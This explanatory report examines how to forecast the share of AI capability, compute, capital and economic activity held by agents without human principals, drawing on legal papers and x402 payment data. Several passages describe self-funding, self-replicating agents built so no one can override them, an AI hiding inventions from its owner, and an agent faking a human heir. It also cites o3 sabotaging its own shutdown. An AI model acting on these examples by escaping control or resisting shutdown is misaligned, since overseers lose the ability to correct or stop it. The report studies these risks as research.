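# Forecasting the Share of AI Capability and Wealth Held by Agents Without Human Principals

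## What it means for an AI agent to have no human principal

An AI agent is a program, built around a trained AI model, that takes many steps on its own towards a goal, using tools such as web browsers, code and payment services. Most agents work for a person or firm that sets the task, pays the bills and keeps the earnings. An ownerless agent is one that no human or human organisation can both direct and draw earnings from. Such an agent could hold its own money, pay for its own computing and keep running after everyone involved with it has gone. The forecasting question is how many of these agents there could be, and what fraction of the world's AI capability, computing power, capital and economic activity they might control.

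Interest in the question comes from the hope that AI agents could help people keep their place in an economy full of AI systems. In a multipolar future, where many AI systems hold power and none dominates, people who could not keep up unaided might still have agents that negotiate and manage money for them. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence without any sudden takeover, have recommended developing such delegates. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, repeats the recommendation but argues that these representatives would help at the margin and are not the whole solution. An agent that acts for nobody is outside this arrangement, and giving everyone a better representative would not bring it in.

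Another argument is that shares of influence tend to stay the same once set. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%, and asks whether humans can expect to keep 99% in the long run. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the argument that they can. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, then each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. Ownerless agents that start with a small share would then keep a small share, unless they can grow faster than everyone else, in which case their starting share is a poor predictor of their final one.

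Christiano's 1% belongs to AI whose goals differ from people's, which is a different category from AI without an owner. An agent is ownerless if no person can draw on its resources. A company can own a badly misaligned agent, and an ownerless one might be harmless or even useful. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) allows for agents that represent individuals or groups, and for agents that operate independently while following consensus opinion and the aims of society.

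### Principals, wallets and running costs

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey chapter for economists, considers systems that plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. The word "agent" also has an older meaning in law and economics, where an agent is someone who acts for someone else, called the principal, as an estate agent acts for the seller of a house. An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who can direct it and claim what it earns. According to Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, the principal funds the agent's wallet, provides its computing, sets its objective and answers for the consequences.

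The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a small working example of an agent with a human principal. On Habermolt, a public platform for deliberation, an agent speaks for an absent person, who can change what it says as their views change. This power to correct the agent makes the person its principal, and without it the agent would only be imitating them.

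An agent's tie to its principal also determines whose total the agent counts toward. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a theoretical paper on welfare economics, assigns every AI delegate to the being whose welfare it serves. It counts the resources the delegate uses as part of that principal's consumption and counts nothing as the delegate's own. If the delegate's objective departs from what is good for the principal, the model counts the gap as a loss to the principal. Agents with no principal can't be assigned to anyone else, so they need a separate category. The ownerless share is that category's size as a fraction of some stated total.

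Agents cost money to run. The largest cost is usually inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, and the principal ordinarily pays for it. To pay for itself, an agent needs funds it can spend without a person's approval. Conventional banking is awkward for this because banks ask which person or company holds an account. Digital money avoids this problem. A wallet is a cryptographic key pair that controls such money. Whoever holds the private key can spend the money, and the network does not check whether the holder is human. Many agents' wallets hold stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. An agent with a wallet can buy inference and server time from any supplier that accepts the tokens it holds.

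### Three meanings of "owner"

Owning something ordinarily means having three things: legal title, which a court would recognise; a claim on the earnings; and effective control, the practical ability to direct the thing, change it or stop it. A person who owns a taxi outright has all three and seldom needs to tell them apart. When software holds its own keys, it is easy to have one of the three without the others.

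A person can hold legal title to an agent without controlling it. In a speculative design paper, Hu and Fangting imagine the family of a dead man whose trading agent is still running. The family has the death certificate, the will and a court order, but no address at which to serve them. They probably own the agent in law, but they can't instruct it or access its money.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026), an article on property law, gives a longer example. A company, Parent, Inc., builds a tool named Orphan AI to search patent records for gaps between existing inventions, and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI finds inventions for which nobody has filed a patent. It keeps them from Parent, creates another AI tool and a new company, and sells medical software that depends on those inventions. Parent receives no money from the business and does not direct it. Fagan concludes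 that Parent would still own all of it under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. Once Parent learned of the new company, it could claim ownership and take control, provided it had access to the code.

A person can also keep receiving an agent's earnings without visibly owning it. Fagan describes an owner who hides every link to an agent and has it send its profits in secret, which avoids tax on the income and liability for any damage. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan quotes, had noted in 2023 that a person could renounce ownership of an AI and still enjoy its services tax-free. A register would list such an agent as unowned even though its owner still benefited from it.

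Finally, someone can control an agent without holding title to it or having any right to its proceeds. A thief who copies an agent's private key has no title, but can direct the money and keep it, and for economic purposes has become the principal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ownership, a bundle of rights that includes the power to transfer, modify or destroy a thing, with guardianship, in which someone manages an AI's affairs for the AI's own benefit. A guardian could give the AI instructions without having any claim to the money it earns.

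The definition of an ownerless agent leaves out legal title and keeps the other two. The drawback is that title is what allows somebody to go to court and recover control. But title alone would give strange answers. Fagan wants the law to find an owner in nearly every case. A traceable agent would belong to its creator. An untraceable one on a private server would belong to whoever uses the server, and one loose in the cloud would belong to the first party that decrypts it and takes custody, with a bounty if nobody thinks it worth the effort. Under such rules, the number of agents without a potential legal owner might be close to zero even if a great many ran with no human able to instruct them.

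An agent that works for a trust has a principal. Trustees make the decisions and beneficiaries receive the benefits, but the trust as a whole is a human organisation that does both. A company, however, might have no people in it. Fagan, drawing on work by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, describes how this might arise in the United States. A person forms a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and withdraws. Under a model statute, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, though Fagan reads this as a rule that the operating agreement can vary. New York's version allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement names. It is uncertain whether courts would let such a company continue. If they did, the agent would have a legal owner but would still be ownerless in the sense used here, because the company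 contains no humans.

### Self-sovereign agents

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of what independence would require. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without needing continued human participation. Such an agent has four properties. Operational independence means it works without real-time oversight. Resource autonomy means it can obtain and spend enough money or computing power to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its own behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

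Qu and colleagues treat these as stages on a road and mark out four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts, computing and money | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Holds and spends its own money, and expects to earn at least what it costs to run | The host closes the machine or account on which it runs |
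| 3. Replicating | Rents new machines and transfers its keys, policies and memory to them | Takedowns that outpace the new copies |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code, and tests the changes before using them | Hard for any single party to stop |

The step from level 1 to level 2 is the important one for ownership, because an agent that covers its own costs may keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears. At level 3, the unit to count becomes a lineage of copies, because the lineage can persist when any one copy is lost. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, but argued that one was possible in the near term.

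The levels measure how little an agent depends on a sponsor, which is separate from whether it has an owner. A level 2 agent whose developer has died has no owner, but a single hosting company could shut it down. A level 4 agent could be very hard to stop and still send all its earnings to an owner. A self-sovereign agent also need not invent its own purposes. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that pursue a high-level objective chosen by the developer, such as survival or steady revenue, and that change only their methods.

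Who benefits from the copies an agent makes of itself depends on how their wallets are set up, and Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. With independent wallets, each copy controls its own key and keeps all its revenue, and the developer has neither control nor benefit. With a shared wallet, all the copies pay into and draw on one fund that the developer set up. The developer profits directly and can restrain the copies by withdrawing money. With dual wallets, each copy runs on a private wallet and, when the balance passes a threshold, transfers a fraction of the surplus, like a tax, to a second wallet it shares with the developer.

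Only an agent with an independent wallet is fully ownerless. A developer who shares a wallet with the agent collects its earnings and controls its funding, so in practice the developer owns it. The taxed copy is harder to classify, because the developer may receive a steady income from it but have no way to instruct it. It is then technically ownerless, since the definition requires an owner to be able to do both. A reasonable approach is to count the money that has reached the shared wallet as the developer's capital and the money that remains in the private wallet as the agent's.

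Qu and colleagues expect the shared and dual arrangements to appear early because they reward the people who build them. That seems right. If profit is the main motive, most of the first self-funding agents will have a human beneficiary, and a forecast that treats every self-funding agent as ownerless will count far too many.

### How an agent comes to have no principal

Some people deliberately give up control of an agent. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed founders, developers and other experts involved with agents that run on blockchains, which are ledgers that many independent computers maintain together. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, was the first such agent to become famous. The interviewees' reasons were largely political and social: decentralisation, privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership. They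 held to these reasons even though the reliability of the underlying models remained an unsolved problem. People who distrust companies and administrators find an agent more attractive because its own deployer cannot override it.

Existing hardware lets an agent hold money that its deployer cannot access. The agent generates its private key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read. Hu and colleagues use this possibility to distinguish autonomous agents from sovereign ones, which people often confuse. An autonomous agent acts without continuous oversight, but some higher power may still be able to take over, whereas no higher power can override a sovereign agent's decisions.

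An interview study of enthusiasts, founders and experts can show why such people build these agents, but not how many others would. One of the motives is community ownership, but an agent that a community really owns has that community as its principal. Qu and colleagues add a commercial reason for loosening control. An agent that can move between platforms is a safer investment, because the usual threats to a money-making agent are account suspensions and policy changes on the platforms it uses. They think other developers will release agents with independent wallets as open-ended experiments, in the spirit of early Bitcoin, and that nobody may be able to say afterwards who did it.

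The remaining routes need no such intention. An agent can create another agent without instructions to do so. Fagan reports Cowen's view that nobody owns the new agent. Fagan would instead give it to the parent agent's owner wherever a link can be found. Neglect is an even more ordinary route. Hu and Fangting point out that a blockchain does not register the loss of a principal. A person may die or lose the phrase that recovers a private key, or a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members vote and hold funds through shared software, may dwindle until nobody votes. Payments continue, but the principal no longer monitors or corrects the agent. Markets and other outside pressures then shape its behaviour, which may drift far from the original objective. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, after domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild.

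Leibo and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, reach the same conclusion through a more sober argument. They expect cases in which no human sponsor can be identified to become common. Their central example is an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Such an AI might at first be useful, for example as a trusted arbiter of some kind of dispute. People might keep using it out of habit for years after the owner's death, until either the AI or the world around it changes and it starts doing harm.

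A person can also arrange for an agent to act for them after their death. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, design a will that, once witnesses have confirmed the person's death, starts an agent with an endowment and a set of memories and leaves it to carry out the person's wishes indefinitely. No custodian can override the agent, and it ends only by a procedure that the person agreed to while alive. Its purpose comes entirely from a human, but the one person it serves can no longer instruct it or receive anything from it. The agent would also spend no more than the yield on its endowment. An agent with enough capital can fund itself this way without selling its labour, though discussions of self-funding tend to merge income from capital with income from labour.

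Both inheritance papers appeared in August 2026 and share an author, Botao Amber Hu, who also led the interview study, so they are not independent sources. Both are design exercises and contain no data on actual inheritances. Participants in the afterlife project draft and rehearse wills on a website, and the project has activated none of them. The papers are better evidence that the route is technically coherent than that many agents will take it. Hu and Fangting's own remedy is a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. In their scenario, the standard fails when an agent creates a false human identity, names it as heir and inherits itself.

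An agent may also escape, in the sense that it goes on running beyond its developer's control and against the developer's wishes.

An agent that becomes ownerless by any of these routes can gain an owner again. Heirs may find the key, a developer may recover a lost system, and under Fagan's rules a stranger could claim it. The number of ownerless agents at any date therefore depends on both how many lose their owners and how many gain new ones or regain old ones. Sealed keys make it harder for an agent to gain an owner again, because Fagan's first taker must get decrypted access to win title, and the hardware is designed to prevent that access.

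### A wallet brings automation

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a long survey by researchers who mostly work on blockchains, lists as a misconception the idea that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and survive by itself. The survey distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on perception and learning instead of fixed rules, and modern agents have a good deal of it. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, and an agent may have none, since an administrator can switch off the servers. According to the survey, a wallet adds to neither kind; it automates payments so that a person does not have to approve each one, which a conventional payment system can also do.

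This is correct about wallets, and it refutes a lot of marketing claims. An agent that calls a commercial model at every step depends on the company that sells access, and Hu and colleagues note that an account ban or the retirement of a model can halt it at once. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens. Even sealed hardware offers incomplete protection. Allen and colleagues describe attacks in which the machine's operator interrupts a sealed program and restores an earlier state, erasing whatever the program has recorded since.

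The objection is weaker against ownerless agents as such. The power to stop an agent is only part of control. A hosting company that can delete an agent does not choose the agent's work or have a claim on its profits. An agent can therefore depend on a dozen companies without any of them being its principal. Its suppliers determine how long it is likely to last, though they may not know it exists. Some of this dependence is also avoidable. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters can be downloaded, and Hu and Long point to services that already sell inference from such models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Allen and colleagues themselves name unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers that researchers should study.

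Counting wallets does not give the number of agents without human principals, though wallets are the easiest thing to observe. A program with a wallet in its name usually has an operator. One wallet may serve a hundred copies under the shared arrangement, one agent may hold several wallets, and an agent that pays through an ordinary account in its late owner's name has none. Bankruptcy makes the count harder still. As Hu and Fangting observe, a blockchain agent that runs out of funds merely freezes, and anyone can restart it by adding more, even decades later.

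An accurate count of these agents would require knowing who can direct each one and who receives its surplus. Control can sometimes be proved, because sealed hardware can certify what code it is running, which could let an outsider confirm that nobody else holds the key. There is no similar proof for earnings, because a public ledger shows that money left a wallet, but not whether the receiving address belongs to another program or to a person hiding income from the tax authorities.

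## How to count agents and define their share

Counting agents requires first deciding what counts as one, even if we know who directs every AI system and who receives its surplus. A company can run a single trained model as thousands of instances at once, each with its own task and memory. One agent can call several models, perhaps a large one for planning and cheap ones for routine steps. Copies of an agent may share a wallet or hold one each. The same system could therefore count as one agent or several thousand, depending on whether the unit is the model, the instance or the wallet.

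Most published counts of AI agents measure registrations, which take almost no effort to make. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the accounts, an average of 88 accounts each. Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. According to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, the security researcher Gal Nagli said he had used one agent to register 500,000 accounts, which would be a third of the advertised total if it included them.

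ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, has similar problems. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and declared at least one service. These make up roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, and a declared service does not prove that a program is running. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created nearly half of the entries, and the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of them. Counting wallets instead of registrations would not fix this, because some wallets belong to platforms that register agents for other people. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

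### When two copies are one agent

The fullest treatment of the problem comes from law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) aims to help courts establish which AI caused a harm. It separates "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which tells AI agents apart from one another. Thin identification is of little use for an ownerless agent because, although it might find the agent's creator, there is no current principal to find. Counting ownerless agents therefore requires thick identity, which is much harder to establish.

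The main example is a household assistant that sets out to improve a home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-weight agents. One or more of these programs uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the programs no longer exist. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen, and whether the other companies' models belonged to the same agent.

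Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is content whenever either gets what she wants, they are effectively one agent, and the law must punish both to deter either. By the same reasoning, copies of an AI count as one agent if they would happily let each other spend a common fund, and as several if they would compete for it.

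The test is hard to apply. In a swarm, it is difficult to see where one set of goals ends and another begins, especially when models from different companies work together. An agent's weights, instructions and memory may be replaced piece by piece until nothing of the original remains. Instances may last anywhere from seconds to years. A copy may carry over only the weights or the entire history, and it may then diverge from the original. Nobody can read goals directly from a model's weights, so an observer has to infer them from behaviour, which can look the same in two agents with different aims.

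Other writers define an agent differently. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to a model or a piece of hardware. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, reviews several rival proposals, including six boundaries that Douglas and colleagues consider coherent: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the whole system with its tools. The choice greatly affects the count. If the weights define the agent, ownerless agents cannot outnumber distinct models, but if the conversation does, a single server might produce thousands in a day.

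Some evidence suggests that the boundary affects what models do. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that no other copy existed. Training can also move the boundary. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes versions of five models trained to identify with different things. Versions that identified with their weights, tools, access and memory combined approved of being replaced by an identical deployment in 75–100% of responses. They approved of an unrelated replacement in 0–9%, except for one model, which approved in 50%. So whether a thousand copies would pool their money may depend partly on how their developer trained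 them.

### The A-corp

To avoid these puzzles, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. When the company forms, an AI manager would receive a cryptographic key that lets it act in the company's name. The manager could give other AIs tokens with narrower powers, such as letting one copy inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank would check an instruction's credential against a public registry, without needing to know whether today's copy is the same agent as yesterday's.

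A registered company need not correspond to a single agent, but Arbel and colleagues expect it to become one. An AI needs money and, above all, compute to pursue its goals, whatever they are. A manager that gives broad powers to an AI with different goals may lose the company's funds and would have no legal recourse, so it has reason to share control only with AIs whose goals it trusts. Companies whose managers trust the wrong AIs run out of money and disappear, and those that remain behave more and more like single agents.

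No A-corp exists, so this is a prediction, and the count could still be wrong because an AI might set up a separate company for every copy of itself. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital requirements would discourage this, and that AT&T has not split into millions of subsidiaries. But human firms create subsidiaries to isolate liabilities, and AIs would have the same motive. A registry of A-corps could easily list several times as many companies as there are coherent agents.

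A bigger limitation is that an A-corp has an owner by design. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that its human owner can take all the assets as dividends and wind it up. The registry would therefore count owned agents and omit ownerless ones. Arbel and colleagues also think voluntary registration would be insufficient. They want the law eventually to require registration for agents that take significant public actions, and to require businesses to check credentials. These rules would shut ownerless agents out of much legitimate trade, or encourage them to find a person willing to pose as their owner.

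Argentina's government has proposed a looser bill that would let AI agents run a company with or without human shareholders. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, even the most autonomous format needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Neither role carries a claim on profits, so a company without shareholders could be ownerless in the sense used here even though a person signs its documents. Arbel and colleagues object, in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), that the bill requires a label in the company's name but no registry, keys or disclosure of beneficial owners. It was still a bill in late September, when ABC Color reported experts' criticism of it in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio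 de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

The A-corp's useful idea for forecasting is to count all the programs that spend from one fund under common control as one ownerless agent. A thousand copies count as one agent if they share a wallet and as a thousand if each has an independent wallet. This rule is practical, but the count is easy to change, since an agent can divide its fund among ten new wallets in a minute. The number of agents would then rise tenfold while their total money and compute stayed the same. It is therefore better to forecast agents' share of a total than their number.

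### Four fractions

Each fraction has the form *S* = *X*(ownerless) ÷ *X*(world), where *X* is a quantity that adds up across agents.

| Share | Numerator | Denominator | Unit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Σ(*w* × *n*) over ownerless agents | Σ(*w* × *n*) over all agents | Reference-agent equivalents | Stock |
| Compute in use | Compute running ownerless agents | All AI compute in use | H100-equivalents | Stock |
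| Capital | Assets minus debts of ownerless agents | Assets minus debts of all holders | Dollars | Stock |
| Economic activity | Value added by ownerless agents | World value added | Dollars per year | Flow |

In the capability share, *n* is the number of instances an agent is running and *w* is the capability of each. Benchmark scores make poor weights, because a model that scores 80 is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 40. A better weight is the number of copies of a fixed reference agent needed to match one instance's work in an hour. This method fails for work that no number of copies could do, so the capability share is the least well defined of the four.

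Compute is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity, but it is harder to decide whose compute it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. It estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the five developers it covers were using about 6.1 million in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

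An ownerless agent that buys inference from OpenAI would appear in these figures as part of OpenAI's use. To calculate the ownerless share, one has to subtract that compute from OpenAI's total and assign it to the agent. Similar choices already affect the published numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that a developer's estimate may change by 10–25% depending on how Epoch treats products in which another company runs that developer's models.

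An agent's value added is its sales minus what it spends on inputs from others. An agent that rents computing subtracts the rental bill, which becomes part of the hosting company's value added. If the agent bought the machine instead, most of that amount would count toward its own value added, even though its work was the same.

Capital is a stock, an amount that exists on a given date, while value added is a flow, an amount per period. Forecasts go wrong when they compare one with the other. A stablecoin worth $1 that changes hands fifty times in a year generates $50 of payments, but it is still $1 of capital. Saving connects the two. An agent's capital at the end of a year is what it had at the start, plus the income it kept, plus or minus any change in the value of its assets.

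### An invented population

Suppose there are 100,000 ownerless agents. Each runs one instance that is half as capable as the reference agent and uses a twentieth of an H100 on average. Each agent sells $2,500 of services a year and pays $1,000 for computing and $300 for data and other services, so its value added is $1,200 a year. It also has $500 in savings. The world has 10 million agents, equivalent in total to 10 million reference agents, and 20 million H100-equivalents in use. World capital is $500 trillion and world value added is $120 trillion a year. These figures are illustrative, though the compute total is close to Epoch AI's.

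| Measure | Ownerless agents | World | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 100,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| Capability | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.5% |
| Compute in use | 5,000 H100-equivalents | 20 million H100-equivalents | 0.025% |
| Economic activity | $120 million a year | $120 trillion a year | 0.0001% |
| Capital | $50 million | $500 trillion | 0.00001% |

The capability share is 50,000 times the capital share, mostly because the denominators differ. The capability total includes only AI agents, whereas the compute total also includes training and research, and the economic totals include every farm, hospital and house. It can therefore be true that one agent in a hundred has no owner and that these agents hold one ten-millionth of the world's wealth. They would need $50 million each to own 1% of world capital.

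### Hard cases

An agent's tokens can be worth far more on paper than the agent could get by selling them. Suppose an agent holds 600 million units of a token that last sold for 10 cents, giving them a paper value of $60 million. The only market is an automated one containing 4 million tokens and $400,000 in stablecoins, which sets prices so that the product of the two balances stays constant. If the agent sold everything, it would receive about $397,000, less than 1% of the paper value. The capital share should use the lower figure, because only that amount can buy compute. This standard is somewhat stricter than the one used in estimates of world wealth, which value human shareholders' stock at the last price, but few of those holdings would lose 99% of their value in a sale.

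Payments between agents inflate any measure based on gross transactions. Say a customer pays agent A $100 for a report. A pays B $90 to write it, B pays C $80 for research, and C pays a hosting company $70. The agents have received $270 in total, but their combined value added is $30. Two agents can also generate any volume of payments by sending the same dollar back and forth, without adding any value. Payment totals, which are the easiest data to get, are therefore at best an upper limit on economic activity. Loans between ownerless agents similarly cancel out when their capital is added up, because each loan is an asset for the lender and a debt for the borrower.

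Some agents that appear ownerless will have a hidden beneficiary. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot determine who controls the companies they charter. Blockchain records provide some evidence of ownership. In ERC-8004, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, an agent's payout address starts as its owner's address. Changing the payout address requires proof of control over the new wallet, and the registry clears the address when the agent's identity passes to a new owner. But the owner's address may itself belong to another program. A sensible estimate is therefore a range, counting only agents that provably have no owner at the low end and all agents without a known owner at the high end. The true capital share is probably closer to the low end of its range than the true headcount is to the low end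 of its own, because people have more reason to hide ownership of a rich agent than a poor one.

How to count a partly owned agent depends on which total is being measured. When a developer takes a cut of an agent's surplus but cannot instruct it, the money can be split according to whose wallet holds it, as with Qu and colleagues' taxed copies. Compute and capability are harder to divide and are better assigned according to who directs the work, so all of this agent's compute would count as ownerless. An A-corp manager may have permission to spend some of the company's money on its own projects, but the owner can withdraw that permission and take the money back, so the whole company counts as owned.

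### From new agents to a share

A forecast of any of the four fractions has to start with entry, the number of agents that become ownerless each year. It then needs the proportion of those that meet the break-even condition, meaning that they expect to earn at least what they cost to run. Once established, agents may create independent copies, and some will shut down, go bankrupt or gain an owner. If *N* is the population, *E* the number of entrants, *p* the proportion that break even, *g* the yearly rate of copying and *r* the removal rate, then:

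*N*(next year) = *N* + *pE* + (*g* − *r*)*N*

If 40,000 agents enter a population of 100,000 and half of them break even, the population gains 20,000 agents. A copying rate of 30% adds another 30,000, and a removal rate of 50% subtracts 50,000, so the population stays at 100,000. If the copying rate were higher than the removal rate, the population would grow even with no further entrants.

The agents' share is their population times their average holding, divided by the world total. All three can change at once. If the population stayed at 100,000 while the average agent's savings grew by 3% a year and world capital grew by 5%, the agents' share of capital would fall by about 2% a year even though they were getting richer.

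## What payment and token data show about agents today

Forecasting the ownerless share requires a starting value, and the best evidence for it comes from payments. Most of this evidence concerns x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025 to let software pay for a web request with a stablecoin. The payments settle on public blockchains, where anyone can count them. Registries of agents and markets in agent-related tokens add some evidence. None of these records shows whether an agent has an owner, so they can give only an upper limit on ownerless activity.

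An x402 purchase has three steps:

1. An agent asks a server for something, such as a database query. The server replies with "402 Payment Required", a status code that web engineers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used, along with a price and an address to pay.
2. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed authorisation for that amount.
3. A service called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The server then delivers what the agent asked for.

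The protocol lets a buyer pay without anyone opening an account or approving the purchase, which would suit an agent without a principal. But a short script can go through the same steps, so the buyer isn't necessarily an AI.

### How much of the money comes from agents

TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm, has made the most direct attempt to separate agents from other software. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million x402 transactions on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million in total, an average of about 26 cents each. Hodge then removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This left $25.62 million of likely commerce, roughly half the total.

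A scheduled script and an AI agent leave identical records, so Hodge used two tests to give a range for agents' share of the money. The permissive test required a payer to go through a facilitator, average less than a dollar per payment, and pay varying amounts. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in the ERC-8004 agent registry or have bought from more than one seller. Payers that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6% of the screened money, and those that passed the permissive test accounted for 7.5%.

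In dollars, that is about $154,000 to $1.9 million over roughly sixteen months, or $9,600 to $120,000 a month on average. Hodge also reports that agents on x402 have moved only about $5,000–11,000 a month in 2026. This agrees with the strict test's average but is less than a tenth of the permissive one, so Hodge's figure is best read as a low estimate. The number of agents making these transfers peaked in the middle of the year and then fell.

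Even the permissive test could miss many agents, because it counts any payer that always pays the same price as a script, and Hodge acknowledges that a single-purpose agent might do that. The screens can also remove agents. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to one address in 52 days, about three every second, at 183,820 different prices. The payments averaged about 0.7 cents and totaled roughly $92,000. The wallet may well belong to an AI agent, but Hodge's screen for bulk flows would probably remove it. The only safe upper limit on agents' spending through these facilitators is therefore the full $52.7 million.

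### Why the published totals differ

Other totals for x402 range from $15 million to $2.6 billion. The lowest comes from Visa and the data firm Artemis, which removed the test payments and wash trading (paying oneself to create the appearance of business) they could identify. *Dune Digest 051* (Armani, 2026) gives an earlier total with no stated filter. For *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every payment they could identify on Base. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count for Base that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis published in October 2026.

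| Source | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armani | Not stated | Launch to March 2026 | 144 million | $35 million |
| Visa | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
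| Grigera Naón, from Chainalysis | Base | Mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million | Not given |
| Bitquery | Base, Polygon, Arbitrum, Ethereum and Optimism | August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

The largest differences come from how analysts identify x402 payments. Blockchains don't label these payments, and the signed authorisations that x402 relies on have many other uses. Ling and colleagues applied several rules to the same 280 days on Base. They got $42.3 billion when they counted everything sent by any address that had ever relayed such an authorisation, $772 million when they counted only the signed authorisations, and $44.1 million when they counted only those relayed by a known x402 facilitator. Bitquery's total is so high because it counted signed authorisations of every kind. A single Arbitrum contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains accounted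 for 88% of that total.

Some of the remaining gaps arise because the sources cover different chains and dates. Adding Solana's 49.5 million payments and $9.0 million to the Base figures of Ling and colleagues brings their total close to Hodge's. Chainalysis probably uses a narrower rule for counting payments than Ling and colleagues do, since its count for Base in the third quarter is barely above theirs for June. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), x402 had passed 165 million payments and $50 million across all chains by the autumn.

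Self-payment matters more for identifying the real buyers. Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet got its money and where its payments ended up. They classed 21% of the payments, which made up 54% of the value, as fictitious because the payer and the recipient were the same address or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% of payments, with 17% of the value, stayed within clusters of linked wallets. Only 15% of payments, worth $12.8 million, reached an address outside the payer's known cluster.

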